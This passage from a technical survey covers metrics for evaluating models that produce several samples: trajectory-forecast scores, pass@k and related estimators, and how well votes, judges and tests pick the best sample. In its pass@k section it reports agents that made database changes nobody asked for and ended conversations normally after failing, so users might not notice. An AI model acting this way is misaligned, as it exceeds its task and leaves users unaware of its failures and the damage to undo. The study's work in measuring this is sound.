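where q is the confidence assigned to that path. A model can no longer get the full benefit of a lucky path that it considered unlikely. The penalty also discourages near-duplicates: if three paths end in almost the same place and share the confidence equally, the closest has q = 1/3 and a penalty of 0.44 metres.

Despite its name, the penalty differs from the Brier score because it ignores the confidence placed on the other paths. This makes no difference with two well-separated paths, where one confidence determines the other, but it matters with three. The expected penalty then has the same formula as the expected loss with two samples and three outcomes, so a model can again score better by assigning zero probability to the rarest manoeuvre.

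The score still rewards including a path for a rare turn, because the penalty can never exceed one metre and a path with zero confidence doesn't reduce the confidence given to the others. If the car does make the turn, having that path may reduce minFDE by twenty metres. The best-scoring forecast can therefore include a path that it gives no chance of happening.

The Waymo benchmark uses soft mAP (mean average precision), which comes from object detection. As Knoche and colleagues explain, the evaluator draws a rectangular window around each true end point, sized according to the vehicle's speed. The most confident predicted end point inside the window counts as a hit, and any others inside it are ignored. End points outside the window are false alarms. The evaluator then sorts the predictions for all vehicles by confidence and calculates how precision (the share of predictions that are hits)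 changes as less confident predictions are included. This produces a score for each type of manoeuvre, such as going straight or turning left, and soft mAP is the average of these scores.

Unlike minFDE, soft mAP penalises a confident path that goes to the wrong place. But it depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged. A good soft mAP is therefore not enough for a planner that must distinguish a 10% chance of a turn from a 40% chance. Errors within the window don't affect the score either. Each type of manoeuvre has equal weight, so rare ones affect the score more than they would if weighted by how often they occur.

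### One distribution, two sets of paths

Most of the pedestrian and pose models above are several years old, but Knoche and colleagues (2026) show that similar problems affect recent driving models. They describe developers who fit their models closely to one metric. On Waymo, for example, a common method is to generate 64 paths and delete those that end too close to a more confident one. Some developers vary the minimum distance with the length of the path, which roughly reproduces the benchmark's windows.

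Some researchers publish two versions of a model. The version of RMP-YOLO for soft mAP scores 0.467 on that metric and has a minFDE of 1.17 metres. The other version scores only 0.383 on soft mAP but has a lower minFDE, 1.09 metres. Each version is better on one metric, so it is hard to say which forecasts better.

Knoche and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training one model, DONUT-NLL, to predict a distribution and then deriving a different set of six paths for each kind of metric. For minFDE, they used the optimisation already described. For soft mAP and miss rate, they drew 3,000 end points from the distribution and put a window around each. They selected the end point that fell inside the most windows, discarded those windows and repeated this until they had six end points. They set the confidence of each selected end point to the share of all windows that it newly covered.

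| Entry on the Waymo test set | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, paths chosen for soft mAP and miss rate | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL, paths chosen for minFDE | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |
| Best of the 12 other entries in each column | 0.480 | 10.8% | 1.05 m |
| Worst of the 12 other entries in each column | 0.380 | 13.5% | 1.18 m |

The two DONUT-NLL entries use the same weights and predicted distributions. One ranks first on soft mAP and last on minFDE, and the reverse is true of the other. The other 12 entries differ much less than these two do, so much of any gap among those 12 could come from how developers choose the six paths rather than how well their models predict traffic.

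The choice of paths can also hide which training method works best. Knoche and colleagues compared three methods. Winner-takes-all training adjusts only the path closest to the outcome, much as the variety loss does. The other two maximise the likelihood of the outcome, either over whole paths or at each moment separately. With the six paths each model produced directly, winner-takes-all had the lowest minFDE on the validation data (1.05 metres), followed by whole-path likelihood (1.09) and moment-by-moment likelihood (1.22). When they derived the paths from the predicted distributions instead, the order reversed, to 1.08, 1.04 and 1.02 metres respectively, so the direct results had ranked the method with the best end-point distribution last.

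The winner-takes-all model got worse in this comparison, which indicates that its distribution was wrong. The paths that should have been best according to the distribution weren't actually the best. In one scene, going straight and turning right were much more likely than turning left. All the model's paths went straight or turned right, and the model gave them a very wide spread to allow for a left turn.

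QCNet, an existing model developed for Argoverse 2, had a more serious problem. One version's minFDE rose from 1.34 to 2.96 metres when Knoche and colleagues derived the paths from its distribution. They attribute this to QCNet aligning its uncertainty with the car's last observed direction. On a bend, this no longer matches the direction of travel, and the model compensates by spreading its uncertainty in all directions. The same version's soft mAP improved from 0.298 to 0.381, so that metric alone would not have revealed the fault.

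The results from Knoche and colleagues cover only Waymo, and in preliminary tests on Argoverse 2 the moment-by-moment method tended to overfit. Waymo checks positions at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, so they choose six positions for each time separately and join them into paths in order of confidence. Nothing guarantees that a car could drive from one position to the next, and the positions in between are undefined. The researchers intend the method for evaluation, not for use in a vehicle. But an entry can lead the benchmark without containing any path that a car could follow, so a high score is weak evidence that a model predicts plausible movement.

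Other recent work scores the distribution directly. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the movements of wild animals, uses the energy score. *Branch-JEPA* (2026), which presents a driving model, reports energy scores for the complete set of paths and their probabilities. It also reports the error of the path with the highest predicted probability, which a deployed system could select without seeing the outcome. The two measures can rank models differently, because a model that outputs only one path may have a smaller error on that path but represent the other possible outcomes less well.

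## Pass@k and other summaries of repeated attempts

In maths, coding and many other text tasks, each sample is either correct or wrong, so evaluators can count successes instead of measuring distances. If every attempt starts afresh, all attempts at a task have the same probability of success, p. A model has one p for each task, and the common metrics summarise how p varies across tasks:

- *Single-sample accuracy* (pass@1) is the mean of p.
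- *Coverage* (pass@k) is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k, because k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
- *All-k success* (pass^k) is the mean of p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.
- *Threshold coverage* is the share of tasks for which p is at least some threshold t.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced all-k success because a company needs an agent that handles the same kind of request correctly every time.

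### Two models with the same accuracy

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can have the same average success rate but behave very differently on individual tasks. In its example, model A has a success probability of p = 0.5 on every task, while model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 50% | 50% |
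| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| All-8 success | 0.4% | 50% |
| Tasks with p of at least 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Tasks with p of at least 0.8 | 0% | 50% |

A mathematician with a proof checker would prefer model A because it almost always finds a valid proof within eight attempts. An airline would probably prefer model B, once it knew which requests to send to human staff instead.

For a task with success probability p, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² and all-2 success is p², so across tasks the two always add up to twice the single-sample accuracy. If two models have the same accuracy, the one with higher pass@2 has lower all-2 success by the same amount. For larger k the sum is no longer fixed, but for a given accuracy, pass@k is still highest and all-k success lowest when every task has the same p. The opposite extreme occurs when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

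Real models can differ in much the same way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, with the database reset before every attempt, and a program checked whether the final records were exactly right.

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Pass@20 | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
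|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot) | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by only one point in single-sample accuracy, but Astra resembles model B and Kimi resembles model A. Astra behaved similarly in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents. On 45 tasks with ten attempts each, pass@k and all-k success stayed close for Astra as k rose, but were far apart by k = 5 for GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6.

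For business tasks like these, Kimi's high pass@20 is probably worth less than Astra's consistency. Li and colleagues examined about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some data and then ended the conversation normally, so a user might not have noticed the failure. In 43%, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for. A user who kept trying until one attempt worked would have to detect each failure and undo the damage.

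### Estimating the metrics from a finite pool

Nobody can observe p directly. An evaluator draws n samples for a task and counts the c correct ones. The obvious estimate of pass@k puts the observed rate, c/n, into the formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues showed that the result is biased. They use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain only wrong ones.

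Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten, and 56 ways to choose five from the eight wrong ones, so the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 instead gives 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2%.

The higher figure is valid even though a task with p = 0.2 has a true pass@5 of 67.2%. The evaluator doesn't know p, so the estimate has to be right on average over all the pools the task could produce. This is easier to check with two samples and p = 0.5, where the true pass@2 is 75%. The pool contains zero, one or two correct samples with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 75%. The plug-in estimate gives 0%, 75% and 100%, for a weighted average of 62.5%.

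For all-k success, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), and the plug-in estimate is too high on average, whereas for pass@k it is too low. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in version because the unbiased one is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. Their plug-in estimates of all-20 success are 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3. With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks solved every time, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3.

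An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Pass@k* that rankings by pass@k are often unstable with few samples.

The best sampling settings also depend on k. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random, so its samples vary more. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. If a developer reports each metric at its own best temperature, no single configuration of the model achieves both scores.

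### Choosing a required success rate

Dragoi and colleagues prefer threshold coverage because it states how reliably a model must solve a task for the task to count. They also prove how it relates to pass@k. If G(t) is the share of tasks with p of at least t, then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^(k−1) G(t) dt.

The formula holds because each task counts towards G(t) at every threshold t up to its own p. The task therefore contributes the area under k(1 − t)^(k−1) from 0 to p, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, its pass@k. Averaging over the tasks gives the formula.

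Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of threshold coverage, with weights that depend on k. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 8, thresholds below 0.2 have 83% of the weight, and at k = 100, thresholds below 0.05 have 99.4%. All-k success is likewise a weighted average of threshold coverage, with weight kt^(k−1) at threshold t, so at k = 8 thresholds above 0.8 have 83% of the weight.

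The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and several versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and successful attempts are made more likely. On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the models trained with GRPO and GSPO had almost the same single-sample accuracy (17.9% and 18.0%). The GRPO model solved more problems at a threshold of 0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%), but the GSPO model solved more at 0.8 (15.4% against 12.0%).

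A threshold counts each task either fully or not at all, so small errors in the estimate of p can change the result. With 16 samples, a task needs at least two correct samples to meet a threshold of 0.10. A task with p = 0.05 still passes 19% of the time, and a task with p = 0.15 fails 28% of the time.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, show how misleading this noise can be. They trained five copies of a model that differed only in random seed. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to raise threshold coverage at 0.10 by 11.3 points over the best single copy, but when they shuffled the recorded results among the copies, chance alone produced an average gap of 9.6 points. They also point out that very low thresholds add nothing to pass@k. With 16 samples, any threshold up to 1/16 counts the tasks with at least one correct sample.

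### Credit for guessing

On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random is correct with p = 0.25, so its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸ = 90%. Its all-8 success is only 0.0015%. Its threshold coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0.2 but 0% at any threshold above 0.25, so a threshold is useful only if it is higher than the guessing rate. *INFUSER* (2026), which presents a way for a model to train itself, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves because guessing inflates the scores.

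Random guessing is less likely to succeed on questions without listed options, but it can still produce a high pass@k when k is large. If there are m equally likely answers, random guessing has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. Answers in the AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would reach 64% at k = 1,024. One set of probability problems used by Dragoi and colleagues had only 30 different answers, and the model, before any reinforcement learning, reached 100% on it with 8,192 samples.

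*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 to limit this effect, but no single limit suits every task. Thirty-two random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right answer, while a program is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests by luck, even at much larger k.

### Whether coverage measures reasoning ability

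Lucky answers are central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on maths, coding and visual problems before and after this training, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the original "base" models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

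Some of the base models' successes could be lucky, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and for 24 of them, at least one sample had valid reasoning. The trained model had valid reasoning for 23 of its 25. The researchers saw the same crossover in coding, where lucky successes are rare.

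Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion by using a stricter metric. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every K up to 1,024.

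This result depends on the judge. If the judge sometimes accepted bad reasoning, the mistakes would matter most at large K, where one accepted sample out of 1,024 is enough. But such mistakes would probably favour the base model, which produces more lucky answers, so they don't explain the trained model's lead. That lead could come from the judge wrongly rejecting valid but untidy reasoning from the base model. Yue and colleagues, for their part, checked only a few dozen problems by hand, so we can't tell from either paper how much of the crossover is luck.

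*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Todd Zhou, 2026) examines which problems a model can no longer solve after training. Zhou trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on olympiad-level maths three times with different random seeds. Average single-sample accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while average pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. All three runs ended below the base model on pass@256, but the average drop was about as large as the variation between runs.

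The overall change was small, but pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them, using separate samples for sorting and scoring so that lucky base results couldn't create an apparent decline.

His explanation starts from the small number of attempts in each training step. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and training compares their rewards. If p is 0.01, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Training on other problems also makes its answers less varied, so a rare correct solution may disappear before training rewards it.

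Zhou then changed the training on problems that the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts, penalising the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour instead of rewarding correct answers. Single-sample accuracy rose further, to 29.0%, and pass@256 rose to 73.0%, so raising accuracy doesn't have to reduce coverage. Ordinary training didn't reduce pass@256 on MATH-500 either, where the base model already scored 96.2%. The study covers only one family of models and two maths benchmarks.

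Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested Qwen and Gemma models on a wider range of tasks. The most common result was higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. One clear exception was BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, where training on maths raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, coverage moved in opposite directions depending on whether the training data was maths alone or maths with some coding problems.

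They also used a language model to identify the strategy behind each solution to 240 questions, with 16 samples per question before training and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's samples used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16 samples for the same question. The base model might have used those strategies too if it had been sampled more times.

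In a simplified mathematical model, Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can be enough to raise or lower coverage at a given k. A rise in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a new way to reason. If pass@1024 falls, the model may still have the strategies it used before, but use some of them too rarely for them to appear in 1,024 samples.

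Part of the disagreement comes from treating pass@k as the boundary of what a model can do. If a model gives every possible text some probability, its chance p of solving a task in one attempt is above zero for every task with a correct answer, and pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain correct reasoning, although only at an impractically large k. Pass@1024 roughly measures the share of tasks that a model solves at a rate above one in 1,500 attempts, since a task with p = 0.07% has about an even chance of being counted as solved.

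People can reasonably disagree about whether such rare success counts as reasoning ability. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) calls coverage "the primary metric" for reasoning capacity. That seems too strong, because at large k a task solved in 1% of attempts adds nearly as much to coverage as one solved every time.

### Changes to the software around a model

The same reversals can happen without any training. An agent's *harness* is the software that writes its prompts, manages its memory and runs its tools. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites the harness while the model stays the same. They tested the candidate harnesses from one run of this method 128 times on each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Pass@1 and pass@128 mostly rose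 together, but the candidate with the best pass@1 didn't have the best pass@128.

On LawBench, where the task is to predict the charges in a legal case, a 20-billion-parameter model in an optimised harness was 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the original harness at pass@1. The larger model took the lead at k = 11 and was ahead by 60% to 56% at pass@64. The final gap is only four tasks out of 100, so it is weak evidence that the larger model covers more tasks, but the disappearance of the 16-point lead is more convincing.

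The optimised harness mostly made the smaller model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve. With the original harness, the model solved 53 LawBench tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With the optimised harness, it still solved 49 of these, no longer solved the other four, and solved seven new ones. The 49 tasks solved with both harnesses accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained on pass@1.

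But a harness can also make a previously unsolvable task solvable. One HotpotQA question required information about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right document in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the newly identified name, found the document 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. So the coverage figure here reflects a real change in what the agent can do.

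### What coverage is useful for

Coverage is most useful when a later step can use a single success, as when a proof checker tests every sample. Search programs can also keep a rare good idea and discard the rest. Zhou argues that extra attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. They add little when the model nearly always succeeds and nothing when it never does.

Self-training also benefits from coverage. Suppose a developer samples k solutions to each problem, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them. Pass@k is then the expected share of problems that provide at least one correct solution to learn from. Single-sample accuracy doesn't measure this, because a model could produce thousands of correct solutions to the same few problems.

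*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model produces one during training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives this idea a theoretical basis. It defines coverage as the probability a model places on good responses, and argues that enough coverage is necessary and sufficient for further training and best-of-N selection to succeed.

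Even so, pass@k before training neither predicts nor bounds what a model can do afterwards, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. *The Flexibility Trap* describes it as an upper bound on the solutions that reinforcement learning can reach, but in the BoxNet result, the trained model solved more of the problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model had. Training on some problems can raise p on others, including ones the model had never solved.

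A large k can also overstate how many problems a training run can learn from at the start. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts adds substantially to pass@1024. But if the model makes only eight attempts at it per training step, the chance that at least one is correct is just 0.8%. Pass@8 is a better guide to how many problems will provide a useful signal early in that run.

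## How much of the best sample a selector recovers

Coverage is useful in training, where a program can check every sample, but what users of a deployed system receive also depends on its selector. *Headroom recovered* measures how well the selector chooses:

headroom recovered = (selected accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (coverage − single-sample accuracy).

The share of the headroom that a selector recovers is 0% if it does only as well as a random pick, 100% if it matches the oracle, and negative if it does worse than a random pick. In Bay and Yearick's test on MATH-500, the majority vote recovered about 30% of the headroom. The selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues used for software repairs recovered 78%.

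The share of headroom recovered depends on the baseline and on the number of samples. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, drew 16 answers from a seven-billion-parameter model for each of 441 geometry problems. Single-sample accuracy was 24.2%, coverage was 68.9%, and their main selector reached 38.0%, which is 31% of the headroom. They report 12.5% because they measure from the majority vote's accuracy (33.6%) instead of a single sample's. With eight samples, coverage was 60.3% and the selector reached 37.9%, or about 38% of the headroom. Doubling the number of samples therefore lowered the share recovered, although users would have got almost the same results.

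### Majority vote

A vote uses only the final answers, so it requires no judge. It works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. It also only works if answers can match, which rules out essays. Programs can still be voted on by grouping them by their outputs on the same inputs.

On the geometry problems, a plain vote recovered 21% of the headroom. Yue and Qu's main selector is a vote weighted by a trained judge's score for each sample. It chose the correct answer 75.6% of the time when at least three of the 16 samples were correct, 13.5% when two were, and 4.9% when only one was, which is worse than picking a sample at random (6.3%). Taking the sample with the highest judge score did better when only one or two were correct (14.8% and 26.6%), but worse when three or more were (67.7%).

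This probably explains why replacing the model with one twice as large raised coverage by 2.80 points but selected accuracy by only 0.58 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 2.5). If the larger model finds the correct answer to a new problem only once or twice in 16 attempts, the selector will usually miss it.

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, similarly changed a sampling method to keep more varied partial solutions. Coverage rose in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. But when they picked the final answer using weights based on the model's own probabilities, accuracy stayed the same or fell in eight of the 15. A majority vote over distinct solutions matched or beat this weighted choice in 28 of 30 comparisons. Even so, with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the vote over up to 32 solutions scored 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for one ordinary sample,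 while coverage was 84.8%.

### A model judging its own answers

A model that reviews its own samples can read the reasoning as well as the answers, so in principle it can find a correct answer that appears only once. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 AIME problems, with eight samples each. GPT-5.4-mini produced a correct answer to 54.7% of the problems but selected one for only 41.9%, recovering 36% of the headroom. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting didn't recover all of the headroom either.

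Jain also reports that the stronger generator had the larger gap in percentage points and concludes that the gap widens with capability, but two models are too few to establish that.

One possible cause is that whatever misleads a model when it solves a problem also misleads it when it checks the solution. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check individual steps in difficult maths, gives mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, and it was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. However, GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's mistakes may simply be harder to spot.

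### A separate judge

Using a different model as the judge helps if that model is good enough. In Jain's test on 86 problems, a stronger model from another family selected correctly on three more problems (3.5 percentage points) than the generator did for itself, and a weaker one on two fewer (2.3 points). These differences are small, but their direction agrees with *Mind the Gap* (2024), which found across several model families that the benefit of checking rises with the checker's ability and falls with the generator's.

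A judge weaker than the model it judges can still do better than a random pick. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts at command-line tasks by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, with coverage at 92.1%, so the judge recovered 38% of the headroom. Jain compared the weaker judge with self-selection, not with a random pick, so the two results are consistent. The judge also had more evidence than it would have in a maths problem, because it could read the error messages and other output from each command.

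On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt at each task from each of three models and had a judge choose among them. The judge's choices solved 78.2% of the tasks. The three models averaged 76.1% and coverage was 84.4%, so the judge recovered 25% of the gap between the average and coverage. But the best of the three models solved 76.8% by itself, so a user who would otherwise have run that model gains only 1.4 points.

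Much of Kwok and colleagues' method is about avoiding ties. A judge that gave each attempt a single score tied in 27% of comparisons. They instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. For one pair of attempts at a database task, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale tied 88 times out of 100 and scored the correct attempt higher 12 times. The averaged score was higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. Repeating the judgement reduces random error but not consistent bias. Doing so 16 times raised accuracy on pairs from 74.7% to 77.5%.

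Adding a different judge may not remove the bias either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with classifier-like judges on nine sets of human judgements. On criteria with graded answers, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with people. Sending the first judge's uncertain cases to a second gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

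### Why a judge can correlate well but choose badly

A judge can pick the worse response to every prompt even when its scores correlate strongly with reference scores over a whole dataset, which is how developers often check judges. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses with true quality 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two with 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores them 0.8 and 0.9 on the easy prompt, and 0.2 and 0.3 on the hard one. The correlation over all four responses is 0.95 because the judge scores the easy prompt's responses higher than the hard prompt's, but it ranks the two responses to each prompt in the wrong order.

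*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder form of this in 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the top-scored response achieved only 21% of the possible gain in average quality. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

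Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. These differences raise the overall correlation between the two sets of scores but don't help with choosing among responses to the same prompt. After Landesberg removed them, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

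*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for how much the correlation within a prompt matters. If scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then a response whose score is s standard deviations above average has, on average, a quality ρs standard deviations above average. The top score among N responses is about as far above average as the top quality, so the judge captures a fraction ρ of the oracle's gain, whatever N is. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts fits this rule to within six points:

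| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These results also depend on which candidates the judge compares. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its share of the gain to 67%, but it was no better at telling the similar responses apart. A small pilot used 24 prompts and several samples from one model, which is closer to how a deployed system works. The overall correlation there was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the gain.

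When the judge picked the better of two responses instead of scoring each separately, the share captured rose from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs were easy because they included an unhelpful response. In a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, comparing pairs did worse than scoring responses separately.

### Tests

Running tests provides information that isn't in the samples. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) drew 50 programs per task from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They kept the programs that passed visible tests, chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, and graded it on hidden tests.

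| Benchmark | One sample | Selected with visible tests | Coverage at 50 | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 93.9% | 98.2% | 52% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% | 56% |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 67.0% | 70.8% | 91% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 100% |

These results are much better than most of those for votes and judges, but they depend on tests that someone had already written. For BigCodeBench, Galanti and colleagues split each task's test suite into visible and hidden parts, so the visible tests probably resemble the hidden ones more than a programmer's own tests would. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add hidden tests designed to catch incorrect programs that pass the original tests, which may be why the selector recovered less on those two benchmarks.

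Selection gets worse when a model has to write the tests itself. With 50 samples from a compressed seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on BigCodeBench rose from 46.3% to 53.5% using the model's own tests and to 67.9% using the supplied ones. To find out why, Galanti and colleagues increased the pool to 500 samples. Across the benchmarks, even perfect use of the test results would have fallen 5.4 to 18.6 points short of coverage, because some correct and incorrect programs passed and failed exactly the same tests. The selection rule lost another 4.3 to 7.7 points. No selector could have solved 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, because none of the 500 programs for those tasks was correct.

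Brown and colleagues warn that tests can also reject correct programs. A longer test suite may still miss a rare bug. If a bug affects a share ε of inputs, k random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^k. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that 1,000 random tests would miss a bug affecting one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time.

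### Why more samples can hurt

Suppose a system draws samples until one passes a checker, then submits that sample. If none passes within the limit, it submits nothing. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and 50 are hard. On the easy tasks, 90% of samples are correct and pass, and the checker rejects the rest. On the hard tasks, 1% of samples are correct and pass, 4% are wrong but pass, and the checker rejects the other 95%.

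| Samples allowed | Tasks with a correct sample | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 2.0 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 3.9 | 46.6 |
| 8 | 53.9 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| 50 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 36.9 | 22.3 |

The checker is equally reliable on every sample. But after two samples nearly all the easy tasks are finished, so the remaining attempts go to hard tasks, where four out of five passing samples are wrong. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two samples. With unlimited samples, the system could solve at most 60 tasks, while coverage would approach 100.

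*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in older models. The study used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and the stricter HumanEval+ tests to determine which programs were correct. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best maximum number of samples was five or fewer for all four models examined, even if sampling was free.

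They also found that weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the tests. If a strong model's single-sample accuracy is higher than the share of a weak model's passing programs that are correct, the weak model can't match it through resampling. Whether resampling can close the gap therefore depends on the two models. Galanti and colleagues used the same two sets of tests and found that a seven-billion-parameter model with eight attempts scored 89.4% on HumanEval+, compared with 85.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model with one attempt.

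An answer key can also be an imperfect checker, because wrong reasoning can reach a correct answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic with manual grading and found that this remained a problem at every number of samples, more so on harder benchmarks. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check the reasoning behind a correct answer to each of 195 geometry problems, without telling it which answers were correct. It judged 12 solutions supported and rejected 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, although GPT-5.4 may have rejected some solutions because the text left out details of the diagram.

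### Several submissions

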